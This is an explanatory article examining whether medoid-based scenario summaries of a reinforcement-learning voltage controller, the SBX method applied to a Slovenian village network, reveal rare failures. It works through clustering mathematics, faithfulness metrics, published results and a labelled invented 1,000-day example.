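# Do medoid-based scenario summaries faithfully represent a policy in rare and unseen conditions?

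## What is a medoid-based scenario summary?

A medoid-based scenario summary explains a learned controller through a few recorded examples of its behaviour. An analyst runs the controller, records what happens, groups similar recordings and shows the reader each group's medoid, which is its most central recording. The medoids, often only two or three, stand in for everything the controller does.

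The controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Most are neural networks, and nobody can read a network's weights as a set of operating rules. An electricity company that wants to use such a controller to regulate the voltage in a village therefore needs another way to find out how it will behave.

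### Policies, episodes and trajectories

A controller's policy is the rule it has learned. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes the policy as $\pi(s) = a$, which maps each state $s$ of the surroundings to an action $a$, or as $\pi(a \mid s)$, which maps each state to a probability for every action. A controller often has only partial information about the state, called an observation.

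Voltage control gives a concrete case. Dobravec and Žabkar (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy in Distribution Network Control*, study a policy whose observation is the list of voltages at the connection points of a local network. Its action is a list of commands between −1 and 1, one for each household with controllable equipment, that shift how much the household consumes or generates. The policy issues new commands every 15 minutes. An episode is one complete run of a policy, here a day of 96 steps. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode or in part of one:

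$$w_t = \big((o_t, a_t), \ldots, (o_{t+L-1}, a_{t+L-1})\big)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and $L$ is the number of steps. Analysts usually cut trajectories into windows of fixed length $L$. With $L = 96$, a window covers a whole day.

A policy that acts 96 times a day makes 35,040 decisions a year. A local explanation covers one of them, such as why the policy throttled a particular solar plant at a quarter past one, while a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. An operator needs both, because requesting a local explanation requires knowing which decision to ask about, and operators won't ask about a failure they've never heard of. A global explanation should direct their attention to the decisions that need examining.

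*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes strategy summaries, which show a policy's behaviour in carefully selected states. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which such summaries helped people judge what a policy can do and anticipate its actions. Summaries of this kind are still a minority approach to explaining policies. Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy by sequences of states and actions, against 88 that build a readable policy, such as a decision tree, either to use directly or to stand in for an opaque one.

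Scenario summaries are demonstration methods that use clustering to choose their examples. Each cluster of similar trajectories counts as a scenario, one recurring pattern of operation, and the cluster's medoid represents that scenario. The main published case is Scenario-Based eXplainability (SBX), which Dobravec and Žabkar apply to a Slovenian village network.

### Centroids and medoids

Clustering divides data points into groups of similar points. In a scenario summary, each point is a trajectory or a list of numbers computed from one. Every clustering method needs a way to define a group's centre, and two definitions matter here.

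The centroid is the average of the group's members. The method called k-means looks for the $k$ groups that lie most tightly around their centroids. Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, give the quantity that it tries to minimise, the sum of squared errors:

$$\mathrm{SSQ} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert_2^2$$

The analyst picks $k$, the number of clusters. $C_i$ is the $i$-th cluster, $x$ runs over its members and $\mu_i$ is its centroid. The double bars with the small 2 stand for straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which the formula squares.

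The medoid is the member of the group with the smallest total distance to the other members:

$$m(C) = \arg\min_{y \in C} \sum_{x \in C} d(y, x)$$

Here $m(C)$ is the medoid of the group $C$. The function $d$ measures how unlike two points are, and "arg min" means the member $y$ for which the sum is smallest. The corresponding clustering method, k-medoids, minimises the total deviation

$$\mathrm{TD} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} d(m_i, x), \qquad m_i \in C_i$$

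where $m_i$ is the medoid of cluster $C_i$. The two formulas look alike, and the difference lies in what may serve as a centre. A centroid can fall anywhere in the space, while a medoid has to be one of the recorded points.

Take five days with midday solar surpluses of 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 16. Their centroid is 11, a value that none of them had. The day at 10 has a total distance of 8 to the others, the days at 9.5 and 10.5 have 8.5 each, and the remaining two have more, so the medoid is the day at 10. The choice of $d$ can change the answer. With squared distances the medoid becomes the day at 10.5, because squaring gives the far-off day at 16 more pull. (Under squared Euclidean distance the medoid is always the member nearest to the centroid.)

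Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw proposed the word "medoid" in 1987, when many clustering methods could handle only geometric coordinates. Their method accepted any table of dissimilarities, even one based on people's subjective judgements. This suits trajectories, because an analyst may want a distance that treats two days as similar although their solar peaks fall an hour apart, and there may be no ready formula for an average. Finding the best set of medoids is computationally intractable for large data sets, so programs search for a good one. The classic procedure, Partitioning Around Medoids, starts by adding medoids one at a time, each time choosing the point that most reduces the total deviation. It then tries every exchange of a medoid for another point, makes the best one, and repeats until no exchange helps. Schubert and Rousseeuw point out that the result can be a local optimum,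 meaning that no single exchange improves it although a better set exists.

For a human reader, the main advantage of a medoid is that it is a real episode. Suppose that the policy charges the batteries at full power from ten until noon on one sunny day, and from noon until two on another. The average of the two days shows charging at half power from ten until two, which the policy never did. In a real episode, the observations, actions and resulting voltages occurred together, and an engineer can look up the date and check the weather. Real days are also easy to name. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels one voltage-control scenario "midday PV peak with high voltages at the feeder end", which any network engineer would recognise. PV is solar power, and the feeder end is the far end of the supply line.

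### An example with 1,000 days

In an invented example, an analyst has recorded a voltage-control policy for 1,000 days and describes each day by its midday solar surplus, which is how far solar production exceeds local consumption around noon, in arbitrary units. On 600 mild days the surplus averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of these days lie between −1 and 1. On 395 sunny days it averages 10, with the same standard deviation. The policy keeps the voltage within its limits on all 995 of these days, and on the sunny ones it does so by charging household batteries with the surplus.

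The remaining five days all have a surplus of 14. On those days the batteries fill early and can't absorb the rest of the surplus, so the voltage rises above its upper limit. A failure is an episode whose outcome breaks a stated requirement, and these five days are the only failures in the record.

The analyst asks for two clusters and gets two medoids, a day near 0 and a day near 10. The failure days are too few to get their own medoid, so they end up in the sunny cluster. A reader sees a mild day on which the policy has little to do and a sunny day on which it charges the batteries, and the voltage stays within the acceptable range on both. They would naturally conclude that the village has two kinds of day and that the policy handles both.

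Lage and colleagues model two kinds of summary reader, and each would predict a day with a surplus of 14 in a different way. The first expects the policy to act as it did in the most similar example. A surplus of 14 is 4 units from the sunny medoid and 14 from the mild one, so this reader counts the day as sunny and expects the voltage to hold. The second works out the policy's goal from the examples and predicts the actions that would reach it. This reader infers that the goal is to keep the voltage within limits and also expects success at 14, unless the reader happens to know the size of the batteries and does the calculation, which nothing in the two medoids suggests doing.

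| Kind of day | Days | Surplus | Actual outcome | Outcome the reader expects | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | around 0 | within limits | within limits | 600 of 600 |
| Sunny | 395 | around 10 | within limits | within limits | 395 of 395 |
| Batteries full early | 5 | 14 | limit broken | within limits | 0 of 5 |

### What it means for a summary to be faithful

Researchers use "faithful" in more than one sense when describing explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their definition does not apply directly to a medoid, which does not describe the policy's reasoning. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation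 Faithfulness* (2026) also includes criteria that test whether an explanation accurately represents the behaviour it is meant to describe, and this looser sense does apply. For a scenario summary, then, faithful means that a reader can use it to predict the policy's actions and their outcomes in a stated range of conditions.

The test that fits this definition is forward simulation, in which people see an input and the explanation, but have no access to the model, and must predict the model's decision. Asking people whether they found the explanation helpful is a different test. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing whether a defendant will reoffend. Medoids run this risk more than most explanations. Each medoid is a real recording, so a reader who checks it against the logs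 will find every detail correct, and can easily end up trusting the summary for days that no medoid resembles.

Someone can be right about a policy's actions and wrong about its outcomes, or the other way around. Lage and colleagues scored reconstructed policies by how often they matched the original's actions and by how close they came to it in value, the total reward earned. In a simulator of HIV treatment, one reconstruction matched few of the actions but still came close in value. On the failure days in the invented record, the reader correctly expects the policy to start charging the batteries but is wrong about what happens to the voltage.

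The definition includes a range of conditions because no summary is faithful everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so it will depart from the model on some inputs. They regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and in which regions of the input space. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining neural networks, adds that for safety reasons an explanation may need to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input, while faithfulness matters less on others. It also lists choices that affect any graded score, such as the distribution of cases tested and the statistic used to combine the results.

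The two-medoid summary shows how much hangs on those choices. Its average fidelity is the share of all recorded days that the reader predicts correctly:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g F_g = 0.600 \times 1 + 0.395 \times 1 + 0.005 \times 0 = 0.995$$

Here $g$ runs over the kinds of day, $p_g$ is the share of days of that kind, and $F_g$ is the share of those days that the reader gets right. Somebody who had never seen the summary and assumed that the policy always works would get the same high score of 99.5%. The score also depends on the weather. In a sunnier period with 50 failure days in every 1,000, it would fall to 95% for the same policy and summary.

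Fidelity by condition gives a separate value of $F_g$ for each kind of day: 100% on mild days, 100% on sunny days and 0% on days when the batteries fill early. This is far more informative, provided that the categories are well chosen. An analyst who uses the two clusters as the kinds of day gets 100% for the mild cluster and 395 out of 400, or 98.75%, for the sunny one, so the five failures are again easy to miss.

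Worst-case fidelity is the score on the worst-predicted day in the stated range. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is zero if the reader gets even one day wrong, as happens here. For a measured quantity such as voltage, it is the largest gap between the predicted and actual values. It does not depend on the choice of categories or on how often a condition occurs, which makes it the right standard where one breach does serious harm. It is also the hardest to establish, because the stated range normally includes unrecorded days.

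### Rare conditions and unseen conditions

A summary can mislead about a condition because the condition was rare or because it was unseen. A rare condition seldom occurs in the setting where the analyst made the record, so the record holds few or no examples of it. The days at 14 are rare, with five examples. A day with a surplus of 5 is probably rare too. None of the 1,000 days comes close to that value, but the same village could produce one under a half-clouded sky. Longer recording on the same network would eventually supply such days.

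An unseen condition lies outside that setting. If the electricity company connects a second street to the same supply line, or several households remove their batteries, the policy receives observations from a different network. Another thousand days recorded on the old network would contain no example of the new one. A condition's absence from the record therefore does not show whether it is rare or unseen. Lage and colleagues use "unseen" differently, for any state missing from the summary, however common it is.

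The two problems need different remedies. An analyst can find a rare failure in the record and show it, and if the record is too short, more days of the same kind will help. An unseen condition requires a test or simulation of the changed network, because the old record contains no evidence about it. Dobravec and Žabkar touch on both problems when they write that extremely imbalanced or highly non-stationary data may complicate the choice of examples. In imbalanced data, some conditions greatly outnumber others, as mild and sunny days outnumber the days at 14. In non-stationary data, the conditions change over time.

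## What do published medoid summaries of a real controller show?

Blaž Dobravec and Jure Žabkar introduced SBX in a 2024 conference chapter, *Explaining Voltage Control Decisions*. They developed it further in the 2025 paper and in *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). Both later papers add a second policy that chooses its actions by comparing the current situation with the medoids.

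*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and Wang, 2022), which slightly predates SBX, also groups an agent's behaviour into scenarios, but it represents each one by a single state. An SBX medoid covers a stretch of time, so it can show a whole day of rising and falling voltages along with the policy's responses.

### The network and its controller

The work is part of DRIFT, a project run by the University of Ljubljana and the Slovenian electricity distributor Elektro Gorenjska. According to the project's research database entry, COBISS's *Deep Reinforcement learning for optimisation of LV distribution network operation*, the partners planned to train a controller on historical measurements and simulated data, install it in a real low-voltage network, and then study whether the method would transfer to other networks. They also expected that they would need to explain the algorithm to network operators before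 anyone would accept it.

The network, at Srakovlje in north-western Slovenia, has 26 consumers, and the policy controls seven of them, called "active" consumers. Dobravec and Žabkar give each active consumer a solar plant with a peak output of 11 kilowatts, and the 2026 work adds batteries. Over a year the solar plants produce more electricity than the network uses, so the main problem is high voltage. The policy has to keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, or 218.5 to 241.5 volts in a 230-volt network. These limits are tighter than the statutory ones, so a day that breaks them counts as a failure for the controller but may still be legal.

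The policy runs only in simulation. For each quarter of an hour, a program takes the measured or reconstructed consumption and solar output, applies the policy's commands and calculates the resulting voltages from a model of the network. The voltages in a medoid from this record are therefore calculated rather than measured, and are only as accurate as the network model.

Dobravec and Žabkar trained the policy over 1,500 simulated days with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward combines voltage quality, network losses and the amount of intervention.

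### From recorded days to three medoids

SBX turns the policy's behaviour into a summary in five steps:

1. The analyst runs the trained policy and records its action and latent vector at every step. The latent vector is the network's internal numerical representation of an observation, taken here from the last layer before the output.
2. The analyst cuts the recordings into overlapping windows of 96 quarter-hours, and may append the actions to the latent vectors.
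3. The k-means method divides the windows into clusters, once for each value of $k$ from 2 to 8.
4. The analyst chooses one of these values.
5. In each cluster, the window nearest the centroid becomes the medoid.

The last step amounts to using squared Euclidean distance. In a cluster of several thousand windows, the medoid under unsquared distance would normally come from the same dense center.

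The published descriptions differ on steps 3 and 4. The text of the 2025 paper describes k-means on the latent vectors, with $k$ chosen by a "silhouette-style" score, but a diagram in the paper labels the clustering as k-means with dynamic time warping. Dynamic time warping stretches or squeezes the time axes of two curves before comparing them, so a shifted solar peak matters little. Euclidean distance compares the days step by step and counts the shift as a difference. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* describes Euclidean clustering, with time warping used only to choose $k$. The researchers take the smallest $k$ at which distances within clusters have stopped falling much, the clusters stay stable across random starts of k-means, and the scenarios make sense to a person. These details affect which day a reader sees, and outsiders can't easily settle them because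 the data are available only with Elektro Gorenjska's permission.

The 2025 clustering used 17,436 windows, but they overlap, so the same days appear in many of them. In the 2026 version, the researchers pad the start of each episode so that every one of its 96 steps can end a window. If they did the same in 2025, the 17,436 windows come from only about 182 days, and most are partly padding. For example, a window that ends at step 24 would hold 24 recorded steps and 72 steps of padding. The clusters could then partly reflect the time of day at which a window ends. Neither paper gives the number of separate days, which matters a good deal for what can be concluded from the data about rare failures.

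### How distinct are the scenarios?

Dobravec and Žabkar settled on three scenarios. The network's operators recognised them as low-load periods with voltages near nominal, ordinary variable daytime operation, and sunny periods with high voltages, especially at the feeder ends. The clusters hold 4,212, 7,312 and 5,912 windows, so the smallest has 24% of the total. Dobravec and Žabkar regard this balance as a strength because each scenario represents something that happens often.

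A pattern that makes up 1% of the record would cover 174 windows. Even if all of them fell into the smallest cluster, they would make up only 4% of it, far too few to shift its centre towards them. A summary with three scenarios of this size describes most of the policy's operation but leaves out such a pattern.

The researchers also tried the method on CarRacing, a simulated driving task, with similar results. They cut the drives into windows of 100 steps, chose $k = 2$ and obtained one medoid for a left turn and one for driving forward. They explain that the track is a loop on which these two behaviours dominate. The summary shows neither a right-hand bend nor the car leaving the road.

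The silhouette score measures how clearly the clusters differ. For a window $i$, it is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

where $a(i)$ is the window's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the window sits firmly in its cluster, a score near 0 puts it on the border between two, and a negative score suggests that it belongs in the other one. Analysts average the scores over all windows. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 indicates strong structure, above 0.5 reasonable structure and above 0.25 weak structure.

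Dobravec and Žabkar report these scores:

| Number of clusters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.096 |

When they recomputed the silhouette for three clusters, they got 0.099, and they do not explain the difference from 0.118. Two clusters beat three if a higher score is better, as it is for a silhouette, while five clusters are best if the numbers are distances and lower is better. Neither reading favours $k = 3$, so the researchers presumably chose it by judging which scenarios were meaningful. Using judgement here is fine, but the number of scenarios is then partly an editorial choice and doesn't show that the network has exactly three kinds of day.

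All the scores are low. A window with a silhouette of 0.099 is on average only about 10% closer to its own cluster than to the neighbouring one. Part of the reason may be that each window contains 96 latent vectors, and in spaces with so many dimensions the distances between points tend to become alike, which lowers the silhouette even where real groups exist. The simpler explanation is that days on this network vary continuously, from dull to bright and from quiet to busy. The three medoids would then be points along a continuous range with many days between them, and a reader would have to guess how the policy's behaviour changes from one medoid to the next.

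A high silhouette would not have ruled out rare failures hidden within a cluster. In the invented record of 1,000 days, the two clusters are far apart and the average silhouette is about 0.88. The five failure days each have a silhouette of about 0.72, because their surplus of 14 is much closer to that of the sunny days than to that of the mild ones. By the usual rule of thumb, they are well placed in the sunny cluster.

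### A second policy that acts by similarity

The later papers use the medoids to build a controller as well as a summary. The controller is based on the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which Eoin Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah introduced in 2023. A PW-Net wraps around a trained policy and makes each decision by comparing the current state with a few prototypes, which are example states that people have chosen to illustrate an action, such as turning left. It multiplies the state's similarity to each prototype by a fixed weight, and the results determine the action. To explain a decision, it lists the prototypes that contributed most.

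Dobravec and Žabkar replace the single states with SBX medoids, so that the new policy compares the last 96 steps with three whole windows. An encoder, which is another small neural network, turns the recent window into a list of numbers $z_t$ and each medoid into a list $e_k$. The activation of medoid $k$ is

$$a_k(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_t - e_k \rVert_2^2 + 1}{\lVert z_t - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \varepsilon}$$

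where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The policy's commands are weighted sums of the activations, $y_t = W a(t)$, which the program may then squeeze into the permitted range. During training, the encoder and weights adjust until the commands match those of the original policy as closely as possible.

In this formula, the activation is large when the recent window closely resembles a medoid and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, it is about 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, 0.11 at 9 and 0.01 at 100. The published formula has no constant term, so if the encoder places an unusual day far from all three medoids, every command shrinks towards zero and the second policy does almost nothing, which would be a poor response to an exceptional solar peak. The encoder may also place such a day close to a medoid. The policy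 then treats the day as routine, and the explanation shows a strong match.

The small number of medoids also restricts the second policy. Its seven commands depend on only three activations, so before the final squeeze every set of commands is a mixture of three fixed patterns across the seven households. If an unusual day requires a different division of the work, for instance because one household's battery is already full, the policy can't produce it.

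When clustering chooses the prototypes, a person no longer decides what deserves an example, as in PW-Net. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), a policy with human-designed prototypes performed best in three of four test cases, ahead of one that used the same number of k-means clusters. The comparison concerns ordinary performance, but a person can also choose to include a rare emergency, which k-means is not designed to do.

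### Rewards and action errors

The second policy is useful evidence about the summary even to someone who will never deploy it. It behaves much like the first of the two readers that Lage and colleagues modelled, who expects the policy to do what it did in the most similar example. It also has a large advantage over a human reader, because it learned from thousands of recorded actions how to turn similarity into commands. So if it goes wrong on some day, a person who has seen only three medoids will probably do no better.

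The researchers ran the original policy, a PW-Net with single-state prototypes, and their own medoid-based policy for 20 episodes each:

| Policy | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Median | Worst episode | Best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 221.8 | 12.6 | 223.3 | 201.0 | 257.5 |
| PW-Net | 220.7 | 17.9 | 222.0 | 185.8 | 249.5 |
| Medoid-based | 211.5 | 14.6 | 216.6 | 168.4 | 231.8 |

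The medoid-based policy matches the original well in a typical episode but less well in the worst one. Its mean reward is about 5% lower, which *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* describes as a modest loss in exchange for an interpretable policy. The median is only 3% lower, while the reward in the worst episode is 16% lower. PW-Net shows the same pattern with smaller drops, 0.5% in the mean and 8% in the worst episode.

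With 20 episodes per policy, each policy's worst result comes from a single day, and the researchers do not state whether all three policies faced the same days. The gap could be partly bad luck. Still, the medoid-based policy's worst episode is almost three standard deviations below its mean, compared with 1.7 for the original, and it would be worth knowing what happened that day.

The reward doesn't show that, because it combines voltage quality with losses and effort. A low score may come from a broken voltage limit or just from a lot of unnecessary intervention. Dobravec and Žabkar write that the number and size of the voltage violations stayed close to those of the original policy, but they publish no figures for either, so readers can't work out how often the original policy fails or whether any of its failures resemble a medoid. The original policy's failure rate is the most important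 missing number for judging whether the summary is faithful in rare conditions.

They do publish a direct measure of how well the second policy copies the original's actions, a mean squared error of 3.218 on recordings held back from training. Unfortunately they don't state how they normalised it, and the possible readings lie far apart. Commands range from −1 to 1, so two of them differ by at most 2 and the squared error of a single command can't exceed 4. As an average per command, 3.218 would mean that the second policy did nearly the opposite of the original, which is hard to believe of a policy that keeps 95% of the reward. If the figure is a sum over the seven commands, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

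$$\sqrt{3.218 / 7} \approx 0.68$$

or about a third of the full range. That is a large error. If the original's commands were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a policy that always issued zero would have a typical error of 0.58.

The CarRacing results suggest a more favorable reading of the 3.218 error. The CarRacing error is 2.418, which the 2026 paper describes as a sum over 100 steps and three controls (steering, accelerator and brake), giving a typical error of 0.09. If 3.218 is likewise a sum over 96 steps and seven commands, the typical error is 0.07. However, the 2025 paper describes 3.218 as the error at the final step of each window, which fits a sum over seven commands better. The 2026 paper gives no action error for voltage control.

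Even an error of 0.68 would be compatible with a good average reward. On an easy day, many combinations of commands produce acceptable voltages, and a command to cut solar output makes no difference after dark. On a difficult day fewer combinations work, so the same error would probably lower the reward more. Similarly, a reader of the medoids can predict the outcome from a rough idea of the policy's actions when almost any reasonable action would work.

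### What the reported checks can detect

Besides the rewards and errors, the researchers check whether each medoid is typical by measuring its average distance to the 25 nearest windows, which is 0.124 on the Slovenian network. A short distance indicates that the medoid lies in a dense region of similar windows. This is a reasonable way to rule out outliers, but a rare failure would score badly because it has few neighbours. An analyst who used the check to choose between summaries would therefore tend to avoid those that include rare events.

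The overlap between windows weakens the check further. Two windows that start 15 minutes apart share 95 of their 96 steps, so a medoid's nearest neighbours may include many slightly shifted copies of the same day. The papers do not mention removing these copies. The average distance of 0.124 is also hard to interpret without the typical distance between two arbitrary windows, which the papers do not report for voltage control.

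The charts are also biased towards ordinary conditions. For each scenario, *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* plots the medoid's voltage over the day, surrounded by a shaded band from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the scenario's windows. The band shows how much a typical day varies, but at every moment it leaves out the highest 5% of voltages, which are the most likely to break the upper limit. Even in the smallest cluster, the 174 windows of a 1% pattern are few enough that they could all fall outside the band. In the invented record, the band for sunny days would end just under a surplus of 12, so it would exclude the failures at 14.

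The voltage charts improved in one respect between the two papers. The 2025 charts showed the average voltage across the network, which can be within the limit even when one house at the end of the line is over it. The 2026 charts show the connection point with the highest voltage in the episode, so a local breach on the medoid day would be visible.

Cluster sizes are the papers' main evidence that the scenarios cover the policy's behaviour. K-means assigns every window to a cluster, however far away the centre is, so the sizes always add up to 100% of the record. The share of windows within a stated distance of a medoid would be a more informative measure of coverage, but neither paper reports it.

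### The operators' judgement and the researchers' own limits

Specialists at Elektro Gorenjska found that the explanations matched their understanding of the network's typical conditions and of how a controller should respond to them. Their agreement deserves some weight because the clustering used a neural network's internal numbers and could easily have produced groups that meant nothing to an engineer. The specialists could name the scenarios, so the summary is a practical starting point for discussing the policy.

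Their approval is weaker evidence that the summary is faithful. The specialists judged whether the examples looked right, and the papers describe no test in which they had to predict the policy's behaviour on a day they hadn't seen. The papers also don't report how many people took part or what they were asked, and Dobravec works for the company. Most importantly, specialists would be expected to agree with a summary of typical conditions, and an operator who finds all three medoids familiar has still learned little about how the policy behaves in rare ones.

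Dobravec and Žabkar wrote in 2025 that SBX does not identify outliers that might matter for the policy's success, and that their offline tests leave out the effect of the policy's actions on what it observes next. In their 2026 paper, they claim faithfulness only where the medoids represent frequent behaviour, and they assume that the original policy is well trained and that the network's dynamics stay the same. They add that rare, safety-critical events may need extra safeguards or deliberate inclusion as prototypes, and leave the search for such events to future work.

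They propose using the medoid-based policy to run a network only under supervision. Hard limits would constrain its commands, rules could override it, and a person would have to approve its actions in new situations or when no medoid is similar enough. They have not yet set the threshold for "similar enough", and they have not reported a field trial.

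## Why does clustering give rare behaviour no medoid?

K-means and k-medoids minimise a total distance to which every recorded day contributes. An extra centre can be placed in a small group of unusual days, which reduces the distance a lot for each of them, or it can split a large group of ordinary days, which reduces the distance slightly for each of several hundred. With only a few centres available, splitting the ordinary days usually lowers the total more.

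K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which the clustering literature calls the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a speech recognition paper, credits this finding to Xiong and colleagues (2006) and describes how the centre of a small group drifts into a large one. The effect can occur even when the groups are not very unequal. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) reports a test on 3,000 artificial points in three clearly separate groups of 2,000, 500 and 500. K-means put 73% of the points in the right group and k-medoids 65%. Each small group held a sixth of the data, far more than most failures would.

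### How far away must a rare group be?

The simplest case has one common group, one rare group and two centres. The common group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The rare group makes up a share $p$ of all days, and its members all lie at the same point, $D$ standard deviations from the common group's mean.

If the rare group gets a centre of its own, the common group has to make do with one. The rare days then add nothing to the error, and the average squared error per recorded day is

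$$E_{\text{own}} = (1-p) \times 1$$

The alternative is to divide the common group down the middle. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out the best positions for this problem, which engineers face when they turn a continuous signal into a few fixed levels. The two centres belong at −0.798 and 0.798, and the squared error of a common day falls from 1 to 0.363. The rare days now have to join the nearer half. Merging two groups with shares $a$ and $b$, whose averages lie a distance $\delta$ apart, adds $\frac{ab}{a+b}\delta^2$ to the error. Here $a = (1-p)/2$, $b = p$ and $\delta = D - 0.798$, so

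$$E_{\text{split}} = 0.363\,(1-p) + \frac{p\,(1-p)}{1+p}\,(D - 0.798)^2$$

The rare group wins a centre only if $E_{\text{own}}$ is the smaller of the two. Dividing both sides by $1-p$ and solving for $D$ gives

$$D > 0.798 \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+p}{p}}\right)$$

For $p = 1\%$ the threshold is 8.8 standard deviations, and for $p = 0.1\%$ it is 26.0. The calculation keeps the dividing line in the middle of the common group. K-means would move it slightly towards the rare days, which slightly lowers the split's squared error and raises the thresholds to about 8.9 and 26.1.

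K-medoids with plain, unsquared distance is much harder on the rare group. With a single medoid in the middle, a common day lies 0.798 away on average. With two medoids at −0.674 and 0.674, the average falls to 0.473, a saving of 0.325 per common day. The rare days are $D - 0.674$ from the nearer medoid, so they get their own only if $p\,(D - 0.674)$ exceeds $0.325\,(1-p)$, or

$$D > 0.674 + 0.325\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

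| Share of rare days | Distance needed under k-means | Distance needed under k-medoids, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 9 standard deviations | about 33 |
| 0.1% | about 26 | about 325 |

A group can be clearly distinct and still fall well short of these distances. In a normal distribution, a value at least 4 standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 30,000 draws, so a group that far out is plainly not ordinary variation. Yet if it makes up 1% of the data, it is less than halfway to the k-means threshold. When a group becomes ten times rarer, the threshold grows about threefold under k-means and tenfold under k-medoids, because k-means squares distances and so gives long ones extra weight.

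Methods called "k-medoids" can have different thresholds. *Impact of different time series aggregation methods on optimal energy system design* (2017) uses squared differences in its k-medoids objective for typical days, so its threshold is close to the one for k-means. SBX clusters with k-means, so the k-means column applies to it.

Real trajectories have many dimensions. The k-means threshold for two centres stays about the same if $D$ is measured in standard deviations along the direction in which the common days vary most. If the rare days lie off to the side of that direction, the factor for a 1% group is about 8. For plain distance, more dimensions lower the threshold towards the k-means one, because the common days then all lie at nearly the same distance from their centre, and squaring distances within a narrow range has little effect on which arrangement is best.

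In 100 dimensions with equal spread, an ordinary day lies about 10 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in every dimension add up. A rare group displaced by 9 therefore no longer stands out by its distance alone. More dimensions also give more ways to divide the common days. In one dimension, dividing the same group again soon brings little benefit. Max's table gives an error of 0.035 for eight levels, so a ninth can remove almost no error. With 100 dimensions, the first eight centres can halve the common group along three of them, and the next eight can halve it along a fourth, reducing the error by another 0.637 per day. The rare group may therefore not get a centre until many more have been added.

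### Where the centres go in the 1,000-day record

In the invented record of 600 mild days around 0, 395 sunny days around 10 and five failure days at 14, the failures make up 1.25% of the sunny cluster. For that share, the formula gives a threshold of $0.798 \times (1 + \sqrt{81}) \approx 8$ standard deviations. The failures lie only 4 standard deviations from the sunny average, about half the distance they would need to get their own medoid.

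That calculation includes only the failures and the sunny days, but some centres also go to the mild days. Max's errors for a normal distribution divided into one, two, three and four levels are 1, 0.363, 0.190 and 0.118. The 600 mild days therefore have a total squared error of 600 with one centre, 218 with two, 114 with three and 71 with four. The sunny and failure days together have a total of 474 with one centre, 192 with two, 109 with three, 69 with four and 44 with five. These figures assume that the sunny days follow the normal curve exactly and that the dividing lines are placed to minimise the error.

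A third centre could save 382 by dividing the mild days, 282 by dividing the sunny days, or 79 by going to the failures. The best division of the record for each number of clusters is as follows:

| Clusters | Centres for mild days | Centres for sunny and failure days | Total squared error | Sunny days that share a cluster with the five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,074 | 395 |
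| 3 | 2 | 1 | 692 | 395 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 410 | about 179 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 306 | about 179 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 223 | about 73 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 180 | about 73 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 140 | about 15 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 115 | 2 or 3 |

With seven clusters, the medoids are four mild days, on which the policy has almost nothing to do, and three sunny days, on which it succeeds. With eight, one centre moves out to 12.6, but the recorded day closest to it is a very sunny day on which the voltage held. A failure day becomes a medoid only with nine clusters.

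Starting the search in the right place doesn't help. Suppose the program begins with three centres at 0, 10 and 14, with the third placed at the failures. About nine sunny days are above 12, which makes them nearer to 14 than to 10. Together with the five failures they average 13, so the third centre moves there. The dividing line then falls to about 11.5, which adds another 20 sunny days to the group, and the centre moves again. It stops at 11, in the middle of the sunnier half of the sunny days.

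A figure in *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows k-means splitting one large group before it separates two small ones. With three clusters, the correct number, k-means fails to separate the small groups. With six, it finds both, but the large group is split into four. The proposed remedy is to start with far more clusters than the data seem to need and then merge neighbouring ones, which keeps isolated small groups separate. An analyst who wants a summary of three examples will rarely start with 20 clusters, so the summary may still miss the small groups.

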